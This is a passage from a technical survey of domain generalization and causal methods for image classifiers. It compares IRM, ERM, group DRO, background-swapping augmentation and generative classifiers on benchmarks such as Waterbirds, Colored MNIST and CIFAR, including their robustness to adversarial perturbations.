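No method beat ERM's overall average by more than one point, however the researchers chose the settings. IRM had a large lead on Colored MNIST only when they chose its settings using the test environment. Networks that rely on colour score well on held-back images from the training environments, so choosing settings with those images favours the networks that IRM is meant to avoid. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings.

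Their ERM networks also beat the best published results on four of the collections. They suspect that a larger network, more varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning explain this. They note that other methods might gain from the same improvements, so the result doesn't refute IRM. It suggests that many earlier gains over ERM came from weak baselines.

Other papers criticise how these methods are tested. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) objects that the usual definition of the task ignores pretrained weights. A network that starts from ImageNet weights may already have learned from images like those in the "unseen" environment. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) argues that a single accuracy figure doesn't show why a method fails, and proposes splitting the error into parts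 with different causes.

### Whether the benchmarks reward invariance

A more fundamental objection is that most of these collections may not contain the problem that IRM is meant to solve. In the earlier example of cows and camels, using the background helped as long as it matched the animal more than 90% of the time. If the match rate in a benchmark's test environment also stays above such a threshold, ERM will score higher by using the background. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves observed that, in every collection except Colored MNIST, the environment changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to the labels.

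On many benchmarks, networks that are more accurate in the familiar environments are also more accurate in the new one, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If a spurious feature helped in the familiar environments but did harm in the new one, relying on it would raise accuracy in the former and lower it in the latter, which would weaken or reverse the pattern. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies as a sign that the benchmark has no harmful shift in spurious correlations. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, for a benchmark to be a useful test, the spurious correlation must reverse in the new environment or become weak enough relative to the noise.

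Colored MNIST meets this condition, but only for one of its three environments. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that standard methods do well when tested on either of the two environments in which colour usually agrees with the label, but badly on the reversed one. Adding a fourth environment left this gap in place when its correlation was weaker but in the usual direction, and nearly closed it when the correlation was reversed, because training then always included a reversed environment. A small change in the set of environments can therefore determine whether a benchmark tests invariance.

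Averages may also hide failures within a benchmark. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a search method called OODSelect and found groups of test images in widely used benchmarks for which the "accuracy on the line" pattern breaks down. A method that searches for such groups would probably find a few by chance, but the researchers report that the images in each group also share a theme, which chance would not explain.

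These arguments weaken DomainBed as evidence against invariance, but they are not evidence that IRM works. On Colored MNIST, where everyone agrees that invariance matters, IRM did no better than ERM in DomainBed unless researchers used the test environment to choose its settings. Researchers still include IRM as a baseline, for example in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026).

### Labelling the groups instead

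IRM is supposed to discover which features are spurious. Other methods need someone to name the spurious feature and record it for at least some of the training images. The usual test is the Waterbirds benchmark, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its training set has four groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

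The background matches the bird in 95% of the pictures, so average accuracy depends little on how well the classifier handles waterbirds on land. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

Group DRO, from the same work by Sagawa and colleagues, trains for that measure directly. With $\theta$ for the network's weights and $P_g$ for the distribution of images in group $g$, it solves

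$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\big[L(y, g_\theta(x))\big]$$

Training gives more weight to groups that currently have a high loss. The method does not use a causal graph or search for stable features.

The results of group DRO depend heavily on how the groups are chosen. Arjovsky and colleagues show that minimising the worst loss across environments amounts, under mild conditions, to minimising some weighted average of their losses. If the groups are the two training environments of Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label between 80% and 90% of the time under every weighting, so it remains a better clue than the digit. DomainBed also used training environments as groups and found no gain over ERM. On Waterbirds, each group is a combination of bird and background. If all four have equal weight, the background matches the bird exactly half the time and is useless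 as a clue. Each of the 56 waterbirds on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. However, a large network can simply memorise 56 pictures, and once their training loss is nearly zero, extra weight has little effect.

Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2023, is less exposed to this danger. It trains a whole network with ERM, then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on a smaller set of images with equal numbers from each group. The last layer has far fewer weights than the whole network, so retraining it takes fewer images. The method can work only if the ERM-trained network has already learned features of the bird as well as the background, but relies too much on the background.

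Roder and Schweighofer compared these methods on Waterbirds in 2026, using a ResNet-50 network and five runs for each method. They trained each method both on all four groups and without the 240 pictures in which bird and background don't match.

| | All groups: worst group | All groups: all images | No mismatched pictures: worst group | No mismatched pictures: all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 93.6% | 33.4% | 68.4% |
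| CORAL | 78.4% | 93.6% | 22.0% | 65.0% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 94.8% | 27.6% | 65.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 94.3% | 15.1% | 60.1% |

With all four groups available, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy by almost 16 points without lowering the average. ERM's features evidently contained enough information about the birds, and most of the problem was in how the last layer used them. The figure for group DRO may understate what it can do, because Roder and Schweighofer used average accuracy to decide when to stop training, so that the decision would not require group labels. CORAL, the method closest in spirit to IRM, had the smallest gain of the three. The comparison did not include IRM.

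Without the mismatched pictures, all three methods did worse than ERM. Every landbird is then on land and every waterbird on water, so the groups are identical to the labels, and no reweighting can separate the bird from its background. The gains in the first two columns therefore depended on 240 pictures out of 4,795. IRM would have the same difficulty with such data, since a background that always matches the label in training looks as stable a cue as the bird's shape.

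## Changing backgrounds and textures in the training images

Editing the training images can separate a bird from a background that always accompanies it, which reweighting can't do. Pasting a cut-out waterbird onto a forest creates a combination that the dataset lacks, and "waterbird" is still the correct label. After enough edits of this kind, the background no longer predicts the label, so ordinary training no longer rewards a model for using it.

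### Giving each bird a random background

In causal terms, such an edit simulates an intervention on the background. For example, one could move each bird in the Waterbirds training set onto land or water according to a coin flip.

| | As collected | After the coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 38.4% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 38.4% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 11.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 11.6% |
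| Chance of a waterbird, given water | 85.2% | 23.2% |
| Chance of a waterbird, given land | 1.6% | 23.2% |

When a coin flip assigns each bird's background, the chance of a waterbird is 23.2% on either background. This is the share of waterbirds in the collection, so $P(Y \mid do(B)) = P(Y)$. Leaving out the 240 mismatched pictures would hardly change the right-hand column, because the coin flip doesn't depend on each bird's original background.

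A real intervention changes the scene before the camera records it, while an edit changes the finished picture. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, work out when the two are equivalent. Let $h_B$ be the features that come from the surroundings, $h_A$ those that come from the animal, and $f_X$ the process that turns both into pixels. An augmentation, which is an automatic alteration of the training images, simulates an intervention if

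$$\text{aug}\big(f_X(h_B, h_A)\big) = f_X\big(do(h_B), h_A\big)$$

Altering the picture must give the same result as altering the surroundings and then taking the picture. Rotating an image of a digit meets this condition, since tilting the paper would have had the same effect. Randomly changing the colour meets it if colour is unrelated to the category, but not if the task is to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

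Ilse and colleagues choose among ten common augmentations by training a classifier, once with each augmentation, to predict which environment a picture comes from. They keep the augmentation that makes the environment hardest to predict, along with any statistically tied with it. On Colored MNIST, this procedure selected random changes of hue and small shifts of position. Ordinary training on the altered digits then reached 74.1% accuracy in the reversed environment, close to the 75% ceiling and above IRM's 66.9%. Unlike IRM's settings, the augmentations were chosen without using the test environment. However, the procedure could select hue only because someone had already put it on the list.

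They also tested the method on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven categories. Random colour changes raised average accuracy in the unseen style from 67.1% to 74.9%, mostly because accuracy on sketches rose from 54.1% to 72.2%. Applying all ten augmentations at once lowered average accuracy to 58.8%. One reason is that animals and people are usually upright, and random rotation removes this clue. It therefore isn't enough to check that an augmentation leaves the label correct, as rotation does.

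The selection procedure can also favour alterations that damage the object. On Colored MNIST, it selects shifts even though the environments do not differ in position. One can guess the environment only by comparing the colour with the digit, so anything that makes the digit harder to read also makes the environment harder to guess. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that users usually can't check whether they have altered all the features of the surroundings and none of the object's.

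### Replacing the background and removing the object

Rotations and colour changes can't turn a forest into a lake. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, use two stronger edits, which require a mask or a box around the object in each training picture. The first edit keeps the object and fills in everything else with new content, and the label stays the same. The second keeps the background and removes the object, so the label becomes "not a waterbird". The training loss for a picture $x$ with label $y$ is

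$$L\big(y, g(x)\big) + L\big(y, g(x_{\text{obj}})\big) - \log\big(1 - p_y(x_{\text{bg}})\big)$$

where $x_{\text{obj}}$ has a new background, $x_{\text{bg}}$ has no object, and $p_y$ is the network's confidence in the original category. The last term is large if the network is still confident of a waterbird when only the lake is left. For this edit, Chang and colleagues cut out a whole rectangle, because a hole in the shape of a bird would give the bird away.

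They filled the gaps with noise, shuffled pixels, repeated pieces of the picture or the output of a network trained to fill in missing regions. The table shows accuracy on images whose backgrounds match or contradict the category. The new backgrounds are noise for Waterbirds and shuffled pixels for ImageNet-9, the nine-category test of Xiao and colleagues.

| | ImageNet-9, matching | ImageNet-9, random | Waterbirds, matching | Waterbirds, mismatched |
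|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.0% | 51.5% | 98.4% | 76.1% |
| New background | 73.8% | 57.1% | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Object removed, hole painted in | 68.7% | 53.3% | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| Both edits | 71.5% | 58.2% | 94.8% | 89.6% |

On ImageNet-9, shuffling the background's pixels gave most of the gain without any generative model, though it still needed the masks. It also raised accuracy on images with matching backgrounds, so part of the benefit came from better recognition in general rather than less reliance on the background.

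The painting network was important on Waterbirds. When Chang and colleagues instead filled the space left by the bird with noise or shuffled pixels, accuracy on mismatched backgrounds fell to 73.2% and 71.7% respectively, lower than with ordinary training. This is probably because a rectangle of noise is an obvious sign that the bird is missing. The classifier can then lower the last term of the loss by detecting the rectangle, without learning to rely less on the background.

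Using both edits lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on matching backgrounds and raised it by 13.5 points on mismatched ones. By these figures, the edits improve overall accuracy only when fewer than about 79% of the birds are on their usual background. If 95% are, as in the training set, ordinary training would get about 97.3% of the pictures right and training with both edits about 94.5%.

The gains were much smaller on the camera-trap photographs of Beery and colleagues. The score here is the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well the network ranks correct categories above wrong ones. At new locations, the best combination of the two edits raised the AUC from 70.2% to 72.3%, with a standard deviation of about two points between runs. Penalizing the network's sensitivity to pixels outside the box, without any editing, gave 72.2%. Adding that penalty to one of the edits gave the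 best result, 74.0%.

Chang and colleagues suggest that the animals' boxes were small and that the painting network had never been trained on such pictures. The tests probably matter too, because Waterbirds and the altered ImageNet-9 pictures were made by pasting images together, and an edit that swaps backgrounds closely imitates that process. Chang and colleagues left one such edit out of their ImageNet-9 comparison for this reason. Neither edit is designed to vary the lighting or the camera angle, which also differ between camera sites.

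### Swapping backgrounds automatically

Drawing a mask for every training picture is expensive. Roder and Schweighofer reduce this work with AutoBackSwap, the method they proposed in June 2026 alongside their comparison of methods on Waterbirds. It works as follows:

1. A person divides each of a few hundred pictures into a 16-by-16 grid and marks the squares that contain the object. For Waterbirds, one annotator marked 287 pictures in a little over four hours.
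2. A small network learns from these to find the object in all the training pictures.
3. The program cuts out each object, and a pretrained network fills the hole in the background.
4. During training, the program turns, resizes and shifts each object at random and pastes it onto a random background.

The method needs no background labels. To pick a background, the program chooses a category at random and takes the background of a picture from that category. If most waterbirds are on water and most landbirds on land, this gives roughly equal numbers of water and land backgrounds.

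Without the 240 mismatched pictures, AutoBackSwap reached 92.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, against 33.4% for ERM. Chang and colleagues' method reached 79.1%, even though it had exact masks for every picture, possibly because it keeps the unedited pictures in training, where the background still predicts the bird. AutoBackSwap trains only on recombined pictures. With the mismatched pictures, AutoBackSwap beat last-layer retraining by only a little more than two points.

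Generic augmentation, which blended pairs of pictures, pasted patches from one into another and changed colours, lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%. Filling the holes with scrambled pixels or the picture's average colour instead of using a network lost only about two points. The masks mattered more than the fill. Accuracy fell sharply when the annotations counted a square as part of the bird only if the bird covered it completely, but including too much background did little harm.

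Results varied more on Spawrious, a benchmark of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. Across its six versions, AutoBackSwap's effect on worst-group accuracy, compared with ERM, ranged from a slight loss (89.1% to 88.9%) to a gain of 38 points (34.5% to 72.5%). CLIP, without training on the benchmark, did better than AutoBackSwap on three of the six. Roder and Schweighofer attribute this to the many dog pictures in such models' training data. Their third benchmark, of vehicles, is also synthetic, so none of their results measures how well the method works on ordinary photographs from new places.

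### Mixing shapes, textures and backgrounds

Swapping the background leaves the object's texture unchanged. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, generate images in which the shape, texture and background can each come from a different category. One network produces a mask $m$ for the shape, another a texture $t$ and a third a background $b$. A fixed formula combines them, pixel by pixel:

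$$x = m \odot t + (1 - m) \odot b$$

The mask is 1 where the object is and 0 elsewhere, so the texture fills the shape and the background fills the rest.

During training, all three networks receive the same category, and together they have to reproduce an image from BigGAN, a pretrained image generator. Additional losses keep their roles separate. For example, the texture network has to match patches taken from the object, and the background network has to produce a scene in which a pretrained object finder detects nothing. After training, each network can receive a different category. One of the resulting images has the shape of a mushroom, the texture of a barrel and the background of a grey whale. ImageNet's thousand categories allow a billion combinations.

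Sauer and Geiger supply only category labels themselves. But other people had trained the object finder on 10,553 images with masks, and the three networks start from BigGAN's weights. The method also assumes that the causal structure is known and that a picture divides neatly into one object and a background, which isn't true of many medical images.

They first tested it on handwritten digits filled with one texture and set against another. In training, both textures indicated the digit, but in the test only the shape did. Ordinary training gave 10.1% accuracy, no better than guessing, and adding generated images without mixed categories gave 10.4%. Mixing the categories raised accuracy to 85.7%, compared with 76.8% for IRM with five environments. The improvement clearly came from the new combinations rather than from having more images. On a simpler version with coloured digits, accuracy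 rose from 35.9% to 95.1%, but they didn't compare this with a classifier trained on randomly recoloured digits. Recolouring might have done as well, judging by Ilse and colleagues' results on their version of the task.

For ImageNet, Sauer and Geiger trained a classifier with three outputs, which predict the categories of the shape, texture and background, and averaged them to get the final answer. The difference in accuracy between matching and random backgrounds on ImageNet-9 fell from 7.3 points to 3.3. However, most of this narrowing came from a 2.8-point drop in accuracy on matching backgrounds, while accuracy on random backgrounds rose by only 1.2 points, from 78.9% to 80.1%. Adding photographs repainted in the style of paintings to the training images, which varies texture, left the difference at 7.4 points, so protection against changes in texture evidently does not extend to changes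 in background.

The generated images also have visible flaws. The texture for a small bird may contain large areas of sky, and part of a dog's snout may remain in a background. Sauer and Geiger conclude that the images can change what a classifier relies on but aren't good enough to improve its accuracy on ImageNet itself, where it fell from 76.1% to 74.0%.

### Steering an image generator

BigGAN can also produce varied scenes without any masks. The generator makes each image from a list of numbers, and changing these numbers in certain directions alters the viewpoint or background in much the same way for every category. Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, use the 60 directions along which the generator's internal values vary most. For each new image, they choose a direction and a step size at random, regardless of category, so that viewpoint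 and background no longer predict the label. One version of the method also uses style transfer to apply the look of the generated images to real photographs. The only supervision is the category labels, including those used to train BigGAN.

The method was tested on ObjectNet, a dataset of photographs of household objects in random rooms and orientations. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-152, a large standard network, with and without two common augmentations.

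| | Crops and flips only | Rotation and colour changes added |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs alone | 30.0% | 37.4% |
| With unsteered BigGAN images | 33.2% | 36.4% |
| With blended pairs of photographs | 34.3% | 38.6% |
| With steered images and style transfer | 34.7% | 39.4% |

Rotation and colour changes alone added 7.4 points, compared with 4.7 for steering alone. Adding steering to rotation and colour changes gained only 2.0 more points, and blending pairs of photographs came within a point of the full method. These small differences may still overstate the effect of steering, because every network that used extra images or blending also had 40 more passes through the data than the ordinary one.

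The method did better on ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and other corruptions to photographs. For the smaller ResNet-18, it reduced a standard measure of error from 87.2 to 74.7, while training on repainted photographs reduced it to 80.8. But blur and noise are no more common in one category than another, so this result provides little evidence about spurious features. The method is also limited to variations that BigGAN learned from ImageNet, and a direction may change the object as well as the background.

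As further evidence, Mao, Cha and colleagues show heat maps in which their network relies on the object while an ordinary one relies on its surroundings. Chang and colleagues measured how much networks focus on the object and found it a poor guide to accuracy. On Waterbirds, the network that focused most on the bird classified 72.4% of the mismatched pictures correctly, compared with 76.1% for a network trained in the ordinary way.

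### What a pasted picture gets wrong

An ideal edit would produce the picture that the camera would have taken of the same animal in a different place. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) writes this as a draw from

$$P\big(X(B = b') \mid X = x\big)$$

the distribution of what picture $x$ would have been with background $b'$. A cow moved from a pasture to a beach should therefore have beach light on its coat and a shadow on the sand. A pasted cow keeps the light of the pasture, and AutoBackSwap doesn't check whether its size or position makes sense. The 2022 paper also describes a case, with written reviews instead of images, in which training on counterfactual examples fails to produce a robust classifier.

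Unlike methods that require someone to name the spurious feature, swapping backgrounds breaks the link between the label and anything in the background, including things nobody has noticed. The *Computer Vision* chapter of the textbook *Applied Causal Inference* gives the example of a photograph of a Staffordshire bull terrier with a breeder's web address in the corner. If the mask covers only the dog, swapping backgrounds will spread the address across images of all breeds.

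This protection covers only what lies outside the mask. In the same photograph, a person is holding the puppy. If the mask includes the person's hands, they will appear with the dog in every new scene and can still serve as a clue to its breed. The same is true of a collar or a typical pose. Varying these requires a different edit, which someone must first think to make.

### Adjusting for the background without editing

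Some methods try to cancel the influence of the background inside the network instead. In *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022) treat the label as an annotator's response to the picture, and estimate the effect of the image on that label as

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_{r} \hat{P}(r \mid x) \sum_{x'} \hat{P}(y \mid r, x')\, P(x')$$

where $r$ is a pretrained network's summary of the picture $x$, and $x'$ is another picture. A small classifier receives the summary of $x$ together with a jumble of small patches from $x'$. During training, both pictures come from the same category. The patches show colours and textures but no overall shape, so the classifier should learn to take the background from them and the object from the summary. To label a new picture, the method combines its summary with patches from 256 random training pictures and averages the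 answers, which should cancel the influence of the background.

The formula is correct only if the summary keeps everything relevant about the object and the classifier uses its inputs as intended, and both conditions are hard to verify. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group was 52.0% with ordinary training (ERM) and 77.9% with the full method, slightly above the 76.9% of group DRO. A version that used one random picture instead of 256 reached 71.6%, so about three quarters of the gain did not require averaging over many pictures. The ERM baseline was also weak, since ERM reached 74.9% in later tests by Roder and Schweighofer.

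Averaging mattered more on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's categories. With a summary network trained without labels, accuracy was 17.3% for ordinary training, 14.1% for the single-picture version and 19.1% for the full method. With a ResNet-50 trained on labels, the full method raised accuracy from 14.5% to 22.6%. But a simpler method, which suppresses the features a network relies on most and has no causal model, reached 22.5%. On ImageNet-Rendition, which contains art and cartoons, the simpler method scored 33.3% with the same network, and the full method scored 32.2%.

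*Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (2021) adjusts the network's attention, the mechanism that gives some parts of an image more weight than others. It trains two complementary sets of weights, one for the object and one for the context. The method uses the context features to sort the training pictures into groups, looks for object features whose relation to the label is stable across the groups, and repeats both steps. It needs no masks and no background labels. *Applied Causal Inference* reports that it outperforms networks with and without ordinary attention, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Like IRM, it can't work if the context always matches the label, because the context will then look stable however the pictures are grouped.

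## Classifying by modelling how an image is produced

Editing the training pictures and averaging over backgrounds both aim to correct a network that maps pixels directly to a label. Some researchers instead build the classifier around how they think a photograph arises. If the animal causes the picture, a classifier could learn how each animal produces pixels, then work backwards from a picture to its label. The way a cow produces pixels should stay the same when cows become rarer.

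### Bayes' rule at test time

An ordinary classifier, also called discriminative, learns $P(y \mid x)$ directly. A generative classifier learns how likely each image is under each label, $p(x \mid y)$, and then computes

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,P(y')}$$

The denominator is the same for every label, so the classifier picks the label with the largest $p(x \mid y)\,P(y)$. If one kind of animal becomes more common, the user can change $P(y)$ and keep $p(x \mid y)$. The classifier can also flag an image that is unlikely under every label, which an ordinary network's confidences don't identify.

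Modelling how an image is produced doesn't by itself protect a classifier from misleading scenery. In the earlier example of cows and camels, the classifier would still give a cow shape on sand only a 32% chance of being a cow, because a good model of cow pictures learns that cows usually appear on grass. With perfect models, the two kinds of classifier would always agree.

A generative classifier could do better in two ways. Its model could treat the background $b$ as a separate factor:

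$$p(x \mid y) = \sum_{b} p(x \mid y, b)\,p(b \mid y)$$

The user could then replace $p(b \mid y)$ with a distribution that is the same for all labels. This is an intervention on the background, and it raises the probability of a cow to 90%. Alternatively, imperfect generative models could make different mistakes from imperfect discriminative ones, and those mistakes could be less harmful for this purpose. Most published classifiers depend on this second possibility.

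### Recognising digits by redrawing them

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduces a classifier that recognises a digit by trying to redraw it, an approach called analysis by synthesis. The classifier uses ten variational autoencoders (VAEs), one trained for each digit. A VAE has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers $z$, and a decoder, which turns such a list back into an image. The decoder for 7s can draw many different 7s, depending on $z$.

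At test time, the method discards the encoders, since an attacker could fool them like any other network. For each digit, it tries 8,000 random values of $z$, picks the best and improves it with 50 gradient steps. Up to a constant, the score for label $y$ is

$$\ell_y(x) = \max_{z} \Big[ -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \|G_y(z) - x\|_2^2 \; - \; \frac{1}{2}\|z\|_2^2 \Big]$$

where $G_y(z)$ is the decoder's drawing and $\sigma$ sets how closely it has to match. The second term penalises unusual values of $z$, so an odd-looking 7 counts as a worse explanation than a typical one.

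These scores can't change abruptly. Suppose an image is at distance 3 from the closest 7 that the model can produce and 6 from the closest 1, and ignore the penalty on $z$. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ changes each distance by at most $\epsilon$, so it must have a length of at least 1.5 to make the 1 fit as well as the 7. Schott and colleagues used a fuller version of this argument to prove that the perturbations needed to fool the classifier have an average length of at least 0.69, provided the search for $z$ finds the best value.

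The table shows accuracy on MNIST under the strongest of many attacks, for three kinds of perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues trained their network adversarially using the second kind.

| | Clean | Total length up to 1.5 | Up to 0.3 per pixel | Up to 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
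| The same, with pixels rounded to black or white | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

Analysis by synthesis did much better than adversarial training on two budgets and far worse on the third, which allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3. Its score measures total length, and changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a length of 8.4, several times the 1.5 in the first test. Rounding each pixel to black or white solves most of this problem, but an ordinary network with the same rounding also kept 64% accuracy at 0.3 per pixel. Rounding also suits MNIST unusually well because nearly all its pixels are already black or white.

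The search for $z$ prevents an attacker from computing gradients in the usual way, so the classifier could have looked robust only because gradient-based attacks work poorly on it. Schott and colleagues therefore included attacks that need no gradients. They also included an attack designed for their model, in which the image is gradually blended with the best drawing of a wrong digit. They acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. The altered digits that fooled their classifier often looked to people like something between two digits, which was less true of the images that fooled the other networks.

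The approach did not extend easily to photographs. A preliminary version reached only 54% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, and it needs a separate VAE and search for every category.

### Deep Bayes and its random scores

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, replaced the long search with an encoder that proposes ten random values of $z$ for each label. Their "deep Bayes classifier" averages over these values to estimate $p(x \mid y)$.

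Li, Bradshaw and Sharma compared several causal graphs for the image, the label and $z$. On photographs, the most robust version had $z$ causing both the image and the label, with no arrow from label to image. This counts against the idea that generative classifiers are robust because they follow the true causal direction. They suggest that the bottleneck helps, since all information about the image has to pass through $z$ in this version.

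On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 per pixel, this version kept 29.7% accuracy under PGD, while the three other generative versions kept between 2.3% and 7.4%. A variant of PGD with momentum reduced the best version's accuracy to about 5%. These classifiers were generally more robust than similar discriminative ones, but the adversarially trained network in the previous table kept 88% accuracy at the same budget.

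For photographs, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma mostly used CIFAR-binary, which contains only the aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. At a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, the best version correctly classified 83.9% of a set of images that all the models had got right before the attack. On all ten categories, two of the fully generative versions got fewer than half of the clean images right. To reach about 90%, they had to model the features computed by an ordinary pretrained network instead of the pixels.

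They also checked whether hidden gradients explained the robustness, and concluded that this was unlikely because attacks that used substitute networks or estimated the gradient were weaker than attacks with the exact gradient. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless circumvented Deep Bayes in 2020, along with twelve other defences.

Running PGD for more steps didn't help Tramèr and colleagues, but when they tried a few thousand random perturbations per image, accuracy on MNIST fell below 50%. This happened because the classifier's scores depend on random draws of $z$, not because it was sensitive to noise in the image. With only ten draws, the scores vary so much that the classifier mislabels even an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier makes a mistake. If each try has an independent 5% chance of an error, 14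 tries give a better than even chance of success.

More draws of $z$ would fix this weakness but take more computation. Tramèr and colleagues then looked for perturbations that work reliably rather than by luck. They suspected that the many terms in the score had made earlier attacks ineffective, and that targeting a single term might be enough.

### Deep CAMA

Deep CAMA, the model that Zhang, Zhang and Li based on their causal graph, is a generative classifier with a separate place for the attacker's changes. Its variables are the image $x$, the label $y$, the manipulable causes $m$ and the remaining causes $z$, such as writing style. Their joint distribution is the product

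$$p_\theta(x \mid y, z, m)\,p(y)\,p(z)\,p(m)$$

The last three factors treat the causes as independent, because setting $m$ from outside breaks any link between $m$ and the label. In the first factor, separate networks process $y$, $z$ and $m$, and another network merges the results into an image.

Training on clean images sets $m$ to zero, which stands for "no manipulation". Because no arrow leads into $m$, the intervention $do(m = 0)$ gives the same probabilities as ordinary conditioning on $m = 0$. The exact likelihood would require an integral over all values of $z$, so the training maximises a lower bound on its logarithm instead:

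$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid x, y, m=0)}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid y, z, m=0)\,p(y)\,p(z)}{q(z \mid x, y, m=0)}\right]$$

Here $q$ is an encoder that produces plausible values of $z$ for a given image and label. If manipulated images are available for training, a second encoder infers $m$ from each one, so nobody has to record the manipulation. After training on shifted digits, the model could redraw a shifted digit as the same digit, centred, by setting $m$ to zero.

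To label a new image, deep CAMA works as follows:

1. An encoder proposes a value of $m$ from the image alone.
2. For each possible label, the other encoder proposes $K$ values $z_1, \dots, z_K$.
3. The model computes how well each combination of label, style and manipulation explains the image, and combines the results into a score for the label:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p_\theta(x \mid y, z_k, m)\,p(y)\,p(z_k)}{q(z_k \mid x, y, m)}$$

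4. It chooses the label with the highest score.

The division by $q$ corrects for the fact that the encoder proposes some values of $z$ more often than others.

A new batch of images may contain a manipulation that was absent from the training data, so Zhang, Zhang and Li let the model continue learning at test time, without labels. This fine-tuning makes the new images more likely under the sum of $p(x, y)$ over all labels, while keeping the original training images likely. It changes only the network that processes $m$ and the encoder that infers $m$. The parts for the label and the style stay fixed, since on the causal account a manipulation doesn't alter how either affects the image. If all the new digits sit too low, for example, the model can adapt to this only through $m$.

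However, this objective doesn't guarantee the right explanation. The networks for $m$ could also learn a change that makes a 7 look like a 1, as long as the altered images become likely under some label. The fixed parts make this harder but don't rule it out.

### Shifted digits, attacks and a wrong graph

Zhang, Zhang and Li first trained on centred digits and tested on shifted ones. Without fine-tuning, deep CAMA was only slightly better than an ordinary network. Fine-tuning clearly improved its accuracy on the shifted digits, even with only 1% of the shifted test images. Fine-tuning on shifts in one direction did not reduce its accuracy on shifts in the other, but an ordinary network got worse at horizontal shifts when the researchers added vertically shifted digits to its training data.

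On MNIST, deep CAMA was much more accurate than an ordinary network under attack by both the fast gradient sign method and PGD, and fine-tuning added another 20 to 40 percentage points. On CIFAR-binary, fine-tuning usually added 5 to 8 points but failed against PGD with a large perturbation budget of 0.2. Deep CAMA's clean accuracy on this task was 88.85%, compared with 95.60% for an ordinary network.

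These gains are hard to interpret as robustness. In the attack experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the model on all the attacked test images, and on CIFAR-binary they compared accuracy on these images before and after fine-tuning. An attacker who knew about the fine-tuning could compute new perturbations against the updated model. Deep CAMA also estimates its scores from random draws of $z$, as deep Bayes does, so repeated attempts might work against it too.

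Zhang, Zhang and Li also tested what happens if the causal graph is wrong. They used artificial measurements instead of images, with a target in five categories, ten effects of the target and five other causes of those effects. They deliberately mislabelled some of the effects as other causes in the model. Accuracy on manipulated data fell as they mislabelled more effects, but the model was still more accurate than an ordinary network when only a few were mislabelled. This supports using roughly correct graphs for tables of measurements. The experiment didn't test whether the graph for images is right, or how much an error in it would matter.

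Zhang, Zhang and Li say that their design assumes manipulations are unrelated to the category, and they leave the case where the two are linked to future work. The cow on the beach is an example of that case. If most training cows stand on grass and the manipulation variable $m$ is zero for every clean picture, the model has to learn the grass as part of how a cow or its "style" produces an image. The design also doesn't cover attacks computed from the network's gradients, because those manipulations depend on both the label and the network. Deep CAMA still resisted such attacks better than an ordinary network, but the causal argument doesn't explain why, and deep Bayes had a similar advantage with no separate variable for manipulations.

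### From denoising to a label

VAEs are poor models of photographs. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, are much better, and researchers have turned them into classifiers too. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes an image $x$ with random noise $\eta$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1 - a_t}\,\eta$$

where $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. A network $h_\theta$ receives the noisy image and the label, and estimates the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

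The same network can score labels. If the label is right, it should help the network to tell the noise from the picture. Up to a constant and a choice of weights for the noise levels, the average error gives an approximate bound on the likelihood:

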